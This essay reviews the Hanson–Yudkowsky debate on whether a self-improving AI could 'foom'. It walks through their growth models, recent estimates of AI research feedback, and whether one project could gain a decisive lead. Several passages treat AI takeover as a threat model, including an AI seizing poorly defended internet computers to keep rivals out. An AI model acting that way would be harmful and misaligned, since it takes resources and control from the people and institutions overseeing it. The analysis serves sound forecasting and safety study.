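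Hanson suggested pausing until Yudkowsky was ready to make his key argument. Yudkowsky wanted to settle the premises one by one, in order. Hanson preferred to hear the main point first, because most of what people say turns out not to matter for it.

### "AI Go Foom"

Hanson had already tried to get to the main point by writing it himself in "AI Go Foom", because he had asked Yudkowsky for his analysis on 18 November and received no answer. The ebook misdates the post. LessWrong's *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom* dates it to 19 November, two days before "Observing Optimization".

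In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky argued that a machine can rewrite all its code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mainly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. The machine can therefore improve more of itself, so its intelligence grows faster than a human brain's, and faster still as it gets smarter. The system with the higher growth rate eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If its growth advantage is large enough, one computer could go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Hanson asked whether this summary was close enough to be worth responding to.

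Most of the dispute is over what "large enough" means. Suppose a system starts with a billionth of the world's output and doubles every year, while the world economy doubles every 20 years. The system would take about 31 years to catch up. Showing that the machine grows faster is therefore not enough to show that it takes over in days.

Yudkowsky neither accepted nor rejected the summary. He said he was rushed and gave a different argument. He would take the history of optimization, including the few times when an invention had improved the process itself, and find any reasonable set of curves that fitted it. He would then apply the same curves to an AI that puts much of its effort into becoming a better optimizer. He claimed the result would be either flat or a foom, depending on whether the AI was above a certain threshold. In Hanson's version, the AI grew slowly at first and then faster,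 with no threshold. Hanson's version also depended on a race between machines and brains, while Yudkowsky's depended on one system's output feeding back into its own ability.

He illustrated the feedback with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant metre per second, it travels ten metres in ten seconds. If instead its speed in metres per second always equals its distance in metres from some fixed point, and it starts one metre away, then after ten seconds it will be about 22 kilometres from that point. But this is only exponential growth, which Hanson already expected from an ordinary economy. The illustration shows why feedback matters, but it doesn't show that an AI would grow faster than an economy, which also has feedback.

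A reader in the LessWrong discussion gave a simpler account of what a foom requires. If each step up in intelligence is twice as hard as the last but adds only a fixed amount of ability, the AI slows down. If difficulty and ability rise at the same rate, every step takes the same time, and progress could be too slow to cause alarm, such as one IQ point every ten years. The AI speeds up only if its ability grows faster than the difficulty.

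Yudkowsky had offered evidence on this point in June, arguing that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and did not need exponentially more time for each equal step towards human intelligence. The reader doubted this because the steps might get harder beyond the human level, and because the pressure might not have been constant, since cleverness is a bigger advantage when the rest of the tribe is clever too. Both doubts are reasonable, but the first matters more here because a foom has to continue well past the human level.

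Hanson accepted that Yudkowsky's argument differed from his own summary of it and asked about its central distinction, between object-level and meta-level innovations. He had the impression that Yudkowsky thought only meta-level innovations raise growth rates. Economists similarly distinguish a new seed that raises the harvest by 10% once from a change that makes harvests grow faster every year. But Yudkowsky had written in June that object-level inventions also speed up progress, by making further inventions possible, and Hanson had quoted that passage in his reply. Yudkowsky had complained in the same exchange that Hanson thought he could predict what Yudkowsky would say next and got it wrong. MIRI printed no further answer from Yudkowsky there.

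### Twenty orders of magnitude in a week

In his next summary, "Stuck In Throat", Hanson described the AI as going from much stupider than humans to much smarter "in less than a week". On 10 December, in "What Core Argument?", he took Yudkowsky to be suggesting that an AI could grow from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world within roughly a week. He guessed that this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, "or sixty doublings". Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings, so the AI would have to double its capability about every two and a half hours.

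Yudkowsky replied that an improvement of twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected it to take some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point. The AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it reached nanotechnology, and by more afterwards.

Hanson then explained that his twenty orders of magnitude measured total capacity to do things, "something like economic product". There are nearly ten billion people, so he reasoned that an AI able to take over the world must be about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one human, and that it would start far below one. About half of the growth therefore came before the AI reached human level, which Yudkowsky expected to take years. The two were also measuring different things. An AI might become a thousand times better at designing machines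 before it had built any, and a measure like economic product would show little of that improvement. Hanson's week was a fair reading of Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" of 1 December, but the twenty orders of magnitude came from Hanson.

Hanson also misread part of a post Yudkowsky had written two days earlier. Yudkowsky had mentioned spending the previous day asking how much of the AI problem comes down to a few large insights. Hanson presented a later passage, about how unlike humans most possible minds are, as the answer. Yudkowsky replied that the two were unrelated and that he had mentioned the question only to say what he had been doing that day.

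Hanson ended his quotation of Yudkowsky with the remark that a week is 10^49 Planck intervals (extremely short units of time used in physics). He joked that he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who hears how vast the universe is and gives up her liver. But a comment in *True Sources of Disagreement* shows that Yudkowsky's sentence went on to give a more relevant figure, that a week is also long enough for 2 GHz processor cores to perform 10^15 operations one after another.

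The two men also disagreed about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky said that mind design would run into them eventually, but not until some way past human intelligence, because human thinking has many visible flaws. He thought scientists spend so much time on false leads and silly ideas that correcting this alone would speed up their thinking at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. His objection is sound, since we can notice a flaw without knowing how hard it is to fix, but it doesn't show that the flaws in human thinking are hard to fix.

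### How much of the dispute was over speed

The next day Yudkowsky listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why* and returned to the count of operations. A 2 GHz core performs two billion steps a second, which comes to about 10^15 in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. He called this range "a narrow window". A process that could take any number of steps would be unlikely to need a number within that range, so he thought a foom would probably seem fast to a human if it happened at all. Earlier that week he had said that neurons run at less than a millionth the speed of transistors, so they would need more than 19,000 years to take as many sequential steps as a core takes in a week.

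The count shows why we shouldn't assume a week is short for a machine just because it is short for us. We can't use it to estimate how long a foom would take, because nobody knew how many steps each improvement would need. Some improvements also require experiments or new hardware, which don't speed up with the processor.

Yudkowsky then added that his core argument did not require a foom in one week and that two years would be enough. This was a large change from the "weeks or hours" of 1 December. The table compares the versions by how often capability would have to double. Yudkowsky did not say how much of the growth would happen in a week or two years, so the middle three rows combine his figures with Hanson's.

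| Version | Total growth | Time taken | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's restatement | 20 orders of magnitude | 1 week | 2.5 hours |
| Yudkowsky's growth up to nanotechnology, in a week | 2 to 6 orders | 1 week | 8 to 25 hours |
| The same growth in two years | 2 to 6 orders | 2 years | 37 to 110 days |
| Hanson's total in two years | 20 orders | 2 years | 11 days |
| Hanson's forecast for the world economy, if sustained | 20 orders | 15 months to 5.5 years | 1 week to 1 month |

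A one-week foom would be much faster than anything Hanson predicted, but a two-year foom would not. Even if the AI grew by twenty orders of magnitude in those two years, it would double every 11 days, which is within the range Hanson forecast for the whole economy. With two to six orders of magnitude, it would grow more slowly than his economy. But the "if sustained" in the last row is a large assumption. By Hanson's dates, the first three growth modes lasted only about 16, 9 and 8 doublings before the next one took over, and he never claimed that one would last for 66.

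Once Yudkowsky allowed two years, his case required the AI to grow much faster than everything around it, and no longer rested on the AI growing at a rate Hanson thought impossible. If today's economy doubles every 20 years, it grows by only about 7% in two, so even a hundredfold gain would give one AI an enormous lead. But if the economy were already doubling every month, as Hanson thought it might after people learned to emulate brains, it would grow about 17-million-fold in the same two years. An AI that improved only a millionfold would fall behind, unless nanotechnology greatly increased that gain. Hanson had hinted at this on 10 December, when he wrote that in a world of emulations the AI would have many more and stronger rivals.

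He also objected that if the AI in the two-year version became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". A one-week foom could be over before anyone outside the project noticed, but in the slower version the project would have to stay secret, or be able to defend itself, while its AI was still growing. Hanson continued to argue mainly against the fast version, and in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* he called it quite unlikely that one team's AI could go from tiny to taking over the world "within a few weeks".

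## Two mathematical models of self-improving growth

Yudkowsky's wheelbarrow example produced only exponential growth. On 5 December 2008, in "Sustained Strong Recursion", he gave a model in which the growth rate keeps rising until computers become infinitely fast. Hanson already had a model in which intelligent machines make the economy grow ten times faster and then keep it growing at that rate. The two models differ in how strongly progress speeds up further progress, which economists have recently tried to measure.

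### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky began with a man who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him each year. The bond raises his income by a fixed amount, like the compiler that can speed itself up only once. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holding grows by 4% a year, so each year's gain is larger than the last. Yudkowsky counted only the second case as strong feedback. He tested for this by asking whether $10,000 falling from the sky would raise the man's later earnings.

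Yudkowsky then applied the test to Intel, whose engineers use computers to design chips. He guessed that chips would double in power every 19 months instead of every 18 if the engineers had to work on computers from 1998, and every 17 months if they received sealed computers from 2018. He invited anyone at Intel to correct him. Ten years of Moore's law makes computers about a hundred times as powerful, so by his guess, that improvement in their tools would speed up the engineers' progress by only 6%.

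Now suppose that the engineers are themselves programs running on the chips they design. Yudkowsky assumed that everyone else runs on the chips too, including customers and investors, and that robot hands and sensors speed up in step. He wrote the speed of computers as s = e^t, where one unit of time is however long chips take to become about 2.7 times faster. This fits the past equally well whether t counts calendar time or the time researchers have spent thinking, because human brains run at a constant speed. The two come apart once the researchers run on chips. If y is the thinking time so far, each calendar year contains s years of thought, and s depends on y:

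dy/dt = e^y

Dividing both sides by e^y and integrating gives −e^(−y) = t − C, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

The constant C depends on the starting point. If C is 1, the researchers start at human speed and the speed of their chips is 1/(1 − t).

| Calendar time t | Thinking time y | Chip speed, researchers on chips | Chip speed, human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | 1.65 |
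| 0.75 | 1.39 | 4 | 2.12 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 10 | 2.46 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 100 | 2.69 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1,000 | 2.72 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 2.72 |

If chips double every 18 months, the equation reaches infinity after one unit of time, which is 26 months. Yudkowsky's verbal description takes 36 months, with the first doubling taking 18 months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and so on. It takes longer because the researchers move to faster chips only after each full doubling, while the equation upgrades them continuously.

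Yudkowsky accepted that known physics rules out infinite computation in a finite time. He expected the researchers running on chips to meet the same obstacles as human researchers, but to get past them sooner. If human engineers would have been stuck from 2020 to 2030, researchers running at a hundred times human speed would also be stuck for ten years of their own time, which is about five weeks on the calendar.

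Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It also left out what interested him most, minds that are better designed rather than just faster. The scenario's most demanding assumption is that everything speeds up together. If a tenth of the work on each generation of chips stayed at today's pace, a doubling could never take less than 1.8 months. Growth would speed up at most tenfold and then continue exponentially, which looks more like one of Hanson's growth modes than a foom.

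Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the word "recursive" in the comments under the post. Hanson thought it could mean either accelerating growth or a loop in which each factor speeds up the next. Whether such a loop led to acceleration was an open question, he said, and he knew of some that did not. Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. He used "adding a recursion" to mean changing a process that follows y = F(t) into one that follows dy/dt = F(y).

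Hanson asked how Engelbart could then have been "not recursive enough", since a process either has this form or doesn't. Yudkowsky returned to the Intel test, asking whether better computers would speed up progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson asked where "tremendous" began, and MIRI published no answer. He had found a gap in the definition, because Yudkowsky was using "recursive" for both a form of equation and a matter of degree.

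Writers still use "recursive self-improvement" differently. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even to cases where humans do almost all the work, while Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem much as Chalmers recommends, by switching to another term, "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress keeps speeding up without any more human researchers or computing power.

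### Hanson's model of a machine economy

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced an early version of his model on a mailing list. The fuller paper, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard growth model:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here Y is yearly output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so if α is 0.25, 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output. Hanson assumed that the three exponents add up to less than 1, which builds diminishing returns into the model. With his figures, doubling every input raises output by only about 71%.

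He then split labour into human workers and machines able to replace them. While such machines cost more than they can earn, nobody builds any. Computer prices fall at a fixed rate, however, and once the machines are cheap enough, investors build as many as will pay. From this Hanson derived the growth rate of the economy:

growth = (a + α′h + γ′p) / (1 − β − γ′)

In this equation, a is the growth rate of general technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Before the machines arrive, α′ and γ′ equal α and γ. Afterwards, α′ is zero and γ′ is α + γ, because machines have replaced human labour in production.

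Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He let technology improve by 1% a year, the population grow by 1.5% and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.35. The two growth rates are then:

- Before: (0.010 + 0.004 + 0.007) / 0.48, or 4.3% a year, doubling output every 16 years.
- After: (0.010 + 0.094) / 0.23, or 45% a year, doubling it every 18 months.

The numerator grows fivefold because labour now improves as fast as computers do. The denominator halves because the economy can spend its output on more workers, who produce more output in turn.

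The result held when Hanson changed the details. If customers still wanted some services from real people, so that α′ fell only to 0.05, output doubled every 27 months. He also let machines take over one type of job at a time, and in one example their share of job types rose from a quarter to three quarters in four years. Human wages rise for a long time in these models and then typically fall about as fast as computer prices, though people who own capital can still grow rich.

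All of these versions assume that outside forces set the pace at which computers improve, which excludes the feedback Yudkowsky cared about. Growth makes one large jump and then stops accelerating, because the richer economy does not make computers improve faster.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production. He chose the learning rates to reproduce past growth, including the 16-year doubling time. When machines took over 0.009 of labour's 0.25, the doubling time fell to 13 months. When they took over 0.01, the model no longer had a steady growth rate, and growth accelerated without end. Hanson set this version aside to "remain conservative". His paper therefore modelled runaway growth ten years before he argued against it, though in a whole economy rather than in one machine.

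### Which model had passed more tests

Hanson's general complaint was that Yudkowsky relied on unvetted abstractions. On 8 December Yudkowsky answered by comparing the two models, asking readers to ignore the conclusions and consider only how well past experience supported the mathematics in each. Both models described a situation that nobody had observed, and he thought most economists would respond to either with "Naaaah". He thought Hanson's model could at best tie with his own, and that his own might win because it introduced fewer new quantities.

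Hanson replied that most readers of the blog could not judge this, and that the thousands of specialists who had spent decades testing models of economic growth were in the best position to do so. He also objected that firms like Intel trade off a researcher's speed against salary and experience, so Yudkowsky's model, in which only speed matters, leaves out a great deal.

Yudkowsky did not mind specific objections, but he found it hard to respond to "insufficiently vetted" unless a member of that community told him which parts had passed vetting and on what evidence. He also doubted that economists' experience would carry over, since all of it was with humans.

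Yudkowsky was right to ask about the parts of Hanson's model, because some were better tested than others. Economists had long used its production equation to describe human economies. But the model gets its tenfold faster growth by assuming that machines can replace human workers one for one, which no economy had tested. Yudkowsky's model has the same weakness. Its starting curve was well documented, but nobody had observed what happens when the researchers themselves run on the chips.

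The two then looked for a judge. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller, an economist who had written a guest post. Hanson was not sure that Miller had done much research on growth and proposed his colleague Garett Jones, who specialised in intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was interested but asked whether Hanson had already discussed the issue with Jones. Hanson answered that Jones had seen his growth paper and liked it, but that they had never talked about Yudkowsky's ideas, though he had once sent Jones a link to one of Yudkowsky's posts. He offered to forward the reply. Yudkowsky wrote back that the reply looked fine, apparently accepting Jones. The comments under the post in the ebook end there, with no verdict from Jones.

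### Reducing the dispute to one number

The day before, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson had given his main reason for distrusting Yudkowsky's mathematics. In a real economy, dozens of factors change together and many speed one another up, "yet usually it all adds up to exponential growth". Anyone who picks two such factors and leaves out the rest, including diminishing returns, can get growth that accelerates to infinity. A real foom, he wrote, would need a feedback loop much stronger than the "muting effects" working against it.

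A simple equation lets us compare the loop with the muting effects. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that

dA/dt = A^k

The number k measures how strongly progress responds to earlier progress. If A rises by 1%, the pace of improvement rises by about k%. Economists call such a number an elasticity. In the table, the first doubling of A takes one year.

| k | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Long run |
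|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | keeps slowing down |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | infinite after 15 years |
| 2 | half as long | 2 years | infinite after 2 years |

Moore's law with human engineers has k = 1 in the equation ds/dt = sᵏ, where s is the speed of the chips. When the engineers run on their own chips, k is 2 and the equation becomes ds/dt = s². Hanson's main model behaves as if k were 1 both before and after the machines arrive, with a faster growth rate afterwards.

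The equation also gives the scale that Hanson asked for when he questioned the word "tremendous". On Yudkowsky's guesses, better computers add about 0.01 to k at Intel, and 1 when the researchers themselves run on those computers. At Intel each doubling would be less than 1% shorter than the last, and a slight muting effect would cancel that. The dispute over framing becomes a dispute over whether k is above 1 after counting every muting effect. On 9 December Hanson came close to agreeing that this was the question. He wrote that how easy it is to improve the parts of a mind, and how much its productivity gains from better parts, "is exactly the debate we've been having".

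Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for industries from farming to semiconductors that put k well below 1 when the number of researchers stays fixed. These industries grew steadily because firms kept adding researchers, so past exponential growth does not show that k is 1.

This counts against Yudkowsky's model because his curve for Moore's law depended on a growing workforce, which the curve doesn't show. His researchers could keep to that curve only if their numbers grew too. But it also weakens Hanson's appeal to experience. In the past, the extra researchers were people, and better technology did little to supply them. If AI can do the research, better AI amounts to more researchers, so the growth of the workforce becomes part of the feedback loop.

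### Estimates of the feedback since 2013

Yudkowsky later moved towards this kind of measurement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on investment in intelligence and state which assumptions it thought history had ruled out. He considered evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that leading philosophical defences of rapid self-improvement, including one by Chalmers, had not supported their growth assumptions well enough.

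Recent studies of AI research often estimate r, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, so that effort rises in step with software, r is above 1 exactly when k is. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that the feedback could then overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. They noted that training a new system takes months and that testing improvements often uses a lot of computing power, but thought developers might find ways around both obstacles.

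Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warned that the data on research inputs and outputs were very imperfect.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulated the loop with a fixed supply of chips. It adds little independent evidence about r, because Davidson and Houlden relied heavily on the same earlier estimates as Eth and Davidson. A LessWrong commenter on the paper noted that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake a formal presentation for evidence. Yudkowsky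 had raised a similar doubt about Hanson's model in 2008.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether current AI systems had already crossed the threshold. Their test multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

- The return to research, which is much the same as r. They estimate that AI researchers and the computing power for experiments have roughly tripled each year, and so has algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. That makes the return 1.
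- The response of capability to efficiency. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, they put this at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- The response of research effort to capability, for which they had almost no direct evidence.

The product passes 1 if each extra point on the index adds about 15% to research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which would then roughly double research effort. That is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate without more people or chips.

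To estimate the real gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's Claude models, released in February 2025 and in 2026, whose scores differ by 16 points. When the first came out, studies had not clearly shown any gain in engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

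The 15% figure assumes a return to research of 1, and Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of algorithmic progress that vary widely. The table shows what their formula gives for four of these estimates, assuming that research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
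| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself, but that 9% comes from a survey and is probably inflated. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2 to 4% a point, which falls short in every row. On balance, the evidence suggests that the loop could not yet sustain itself, but a modest change in the inputs could reverse that conclusion.

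The AI companies' own measurements show a rising trend but are hard to convert into any of the three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. The models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

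Lines of code measure how much engineers produce but not how much they discover. OpenAI's figure measures an input to research, so if algorithms have not improved correspondingly faster, the return on that input has fallen. Users' own reports are also uncertain. Becker and colleagues (2025) measured the productivity of experienced open-source programmers and found that the AI tools of early 2025 reduced it.

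Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose training a model depends on two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. If that process came to need no computing power at all, overall efficiency would at most double, and all further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help some parts of research more than others, especially parts where people can easily check an improvement. This is a measurable form of Hanson's muting effect.

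A shortage of computing power could have the same effect. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that recent algorithmic improvements have mostly helped large training runs. In the most extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms stop helping at all unless training runs also get bigger, so self-improvement through software alone would stall. But developers may have found improvements that favor large runs because they were building bigger systems anyway, and they might look for other kinds if chips became the limit.

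The fullest version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues combines Yudkowsky's and Hanson's feedback loops. In Yudkowsky's, better AI does better research, which produces better AI. In Hanson's, machines raise output, and the economy spends some of it on more machines. The model adds the strengths of the two loops, so growth could accelerate even if neither were strong enough alone. Output can stand for the income of a whole country or the revenue of one AI company, and the condition for acceleration has the same form either way. A measured combined strength above 1 would therefore not show whether the growth stays inside one project.

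## Whether one project could pull ahead of all the others

A feedback loop can run inside one project or across a whole industry, so Hanson and Yudkowsky also had to argue about where the growth would happen. In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December 2008, Hanson called locality "the real sticking point". This was their clearest dispute over a claim, because both men accepted the question of how far one AI project could get ahead of the rest and answered it differently.

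### What makes a lead large or small

Hanson had broken the question into parts three weeks earlier, in "Friendliness Factors". He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked what determines how much better the best product will be than the second best or the average one. His list has fifteen factors:

| Factor | Effect on the gap between competitors |
|---|---|
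| Resource variance | Wider if firms start with very different resources |
| Cumulative advantage | Wider if winning one round helps a firm win the next |
| Grab it first | Wider if a valuable resource costs little to seize and defend |
| Competitor count | More firms bring second place closer to the best but leave the average further behind |
| Competitor effort | Wider if firms work longer or spend more before the products compete |
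| Lumpy design | Wider if quality depends on a few crucial choices |
| Interdependence | Narrower if firms need inputs from one another |
| Info leaks | Narrower if firms can copy the best |
| Shared standards | Narrower, because firms can make better use of leaks |
| Legal barriers | Wider if the law stops firms from sharing |
| Anti-trust | Narrower if society stops a few firms from winning too much |
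| Sharing deals | Firms that own parts of one another share more information, but mind a wide gap less |
| Niche density | More firms survive if each can adapt to its own niche |
| Quality sensitivity | A lead in quality may win many customers or few |
| Network effects | Users may all prefer the same product, whatever its quality |

People's heights illustrate how the number of competitors affects the leader's margin. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the taller of two men picked at random will be 8 cm taller than the other on average. The tallest of ten will be only about 4 cm taller than the second tallest, but 11 cm taller than the average.

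Lumpy design matters most for the rest of the argument. Suppose quality depends on one choice worth 100 points, which each firm has an even chance of getting right. Two firms will then differ by 50 points on average. If quality depends instead on a hundred separate choices worth one point each, with the same odds, they will differ by about six points on average.

Hanson had argued in June that early adopters gained a smaller lead with each transition. He now thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more evenly mainly because information leaked more easily, which he attributed partly to people sharing more standards.

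Yudkowsky objected to the word "Friendliness" in Hanson's title, but agreed with every factor on the list after Hanson reworded a sentence. He added that competitors with very different designs will vary more and find it harder to use one another's leaks. He also thought competitors are more likely to share information if they have similar values and are not racing for a single prize. Any number of firms can use a good design, he argued, but an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs out. He gave most weight to "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

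Hanson added many of these suggestions to his list, so some of the fifteen factors, probably including anti-trust, came from Yudkowsky. But Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why an AI would gain more from past successes than a human team with good tools. They agreed on nearly all the factors but disagreed about how strong each would be in AI.

### Self-sufficiency and trade

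On 27 November Hanson posted extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", which argued that futurists expect too much self-sufficiency. For example, some imagine space colonies that make almost everything they need, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants one. He thought people who expect one group to take over the world make a similar mistake by assuming a field of technology so powerful and so independent of other fields that a few researchers could keep producing all the advances it needs. He wrote that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but so were small groups that traded with everyone else, and the traders were still far ahead.

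Yudkowsky answered that although sending information costs almost nothing, a typical computer in 2008 did its hard calculations on its own chips instead of sending them to distant specialised ones. He admitted that this example proved nothing, and it is weaker now because most people who use AI models send their requests to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky argued that races become less stable as competitors bring more of their supply chain in-house. If a laboratory improves a battery by 50% today, its rivals have years to respond, because someone first has to build a factory. He then imagined emulated researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people and can rebuild their own hardware immediately. They get almost a year of thinking time in fifty minutes. If one team learns to think 50% faster and its rivals take fifty minutes to catch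 up, that team gains an extra half-year of thinking time, which it can use to look for further improvements.

Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, and meant it only to show how a short lead could grow. Hanson asked whether the scenario depended on a team being able to manufacture everything on site and double its output in much less than a day. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how much computing hardware the team already had. He also granted that trade would weaken the effect, because a 50% advantage would not grow much if each group got most of its improvements from outside. So both accepted that trade keeps competitors from pulling far ahead of each other, and the question was whether AI projects would have much to trade.

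### Hanson's praise of Cyc

Hanson thought the projects would trade knowledge. In "I Heart Cyc", posted on 1 December, he defended the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, who had built a self-improving program called Eurisko in the 1980s. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated program of its kind, but he believed Lenat had since been wasting his life on Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts that people enter by hand.

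Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so people should enter facts until a system knows enough to read and ask questions. Hanson found this reasonable, and argued that anyone who admired Eurisko should take its inventor's conclusion seriously. He added that if design mattered less than most researchers thought, a foom based on better design was less plausible. He did not expect Lenat's Cyc to produce human-level AI soon, because it contained only a small fraction of what people know.

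Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would be left with a few simple pieces of mathematics. Hanson replied that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word they heard or spoke with a random symbol. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already do many things chimpanzees can't, and that nobody knew which weak ability would lead to stronger ones.

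Hanson shows in his reply that the symbol test is unfair to any system that works through language. But he doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main objection, which was that stored sentences don't amount to knowledge.

### Barriers between AI projects

Two days later Yudkowsky gave his case for a local foom in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He began with the human brain, whose specialised parts pass information to one another. Since every human skill draws on many of these parts, he doubted that anyone could build an AI with human-like ability in biology research and nothing else. He compared such an AI to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. So he expected one broad system rather than many narrow ones that depended on trade.

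He then argued that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of an apple and builds its later thoughts on that concept. They would need a special language to exchange those thoughts even if both ran the same code, and different designs would make this much harder. In 2008 a developer could get a database of chess games, but not a set of ready-made concepts to plug into a new program. Cheaper computing would further discourage such trade, because each project could relearn the concepts from raw data.

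Improvements to code would be hard to trade for a similar reason. An AI can change its own code more easily than it can adapt the change for a system with a different design. To adapt it, an AI would have to understand the theory of AI, and Yudkowsky thought the takeoff should already have started by the time one did.

This last step leaves out the human engineers, who can carry an idea from one project to another by reading a paper or changing jobs, long before any AI understands it. Yudkowsky allowed for some of this, since he thought major insights might be worth selling, but he observed that few algorithms had spread widely.

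Hanson replied on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins". He presented barriers between designs as Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a local foom, leaving out the argument about the brain. He wrote that new technologies usually begin in many styles and then converge on one. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail, for example, once looked like serious options. He was not surprised that the visionaries Yudkowsky met at conferences all had incompatible designs, because academics gain more from writing papers than from making systems work together. He argued that commercial developers try harder to follow common standards, and that people who start from scratch rarely beat a group whose members share improvements.

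### How much twenty insights would add up to

In "Wrapping Up," Hanson expected many AI developers with real customers to follow common standards and share most of their content. AIs would improve mainly by accumulating more content, at a rate that depended on how much they already had. The whole industry might then grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead.

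In his comment, Yudkowsky quoted the line about one project getting ahead but answered a different question. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun one another than to argue that they won't outrun humans as a group. That may be true, but it did not help his case for a local intelligence explosion.

In the post itself, Hanson had also imagined a project finding twenty deep insights, each of which doubled its system's effectiveness and so gave the project just enough extra ability to find the next one. Together, the twenty doublings would make the system about a million times as effective. Hanson thought this was "nowhere near enough" for a local foom, which would need many more insights or much bigger ones.

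Whether a factor of a million is enough depends on the total required. Three days later, Hanson guessed twenty orders of magnitude, which would take 67 insights of this size. Yudkowsky replied with two to six orders of magnitude, which would take 7 to 20. The factor of a million that Hanson had dismissed was therefore the top of Yudkowsky's range, though the two men were measuring different things.

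Hanson's better objection was that AI research did not seem to contain many such insights. He had seen endless variations on a few recycled designs. Yudkowsky replied under another post that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone can find them in a reasonable time. Hanson's objection mainly concerned the second question, but the case for a local foom depends on both.

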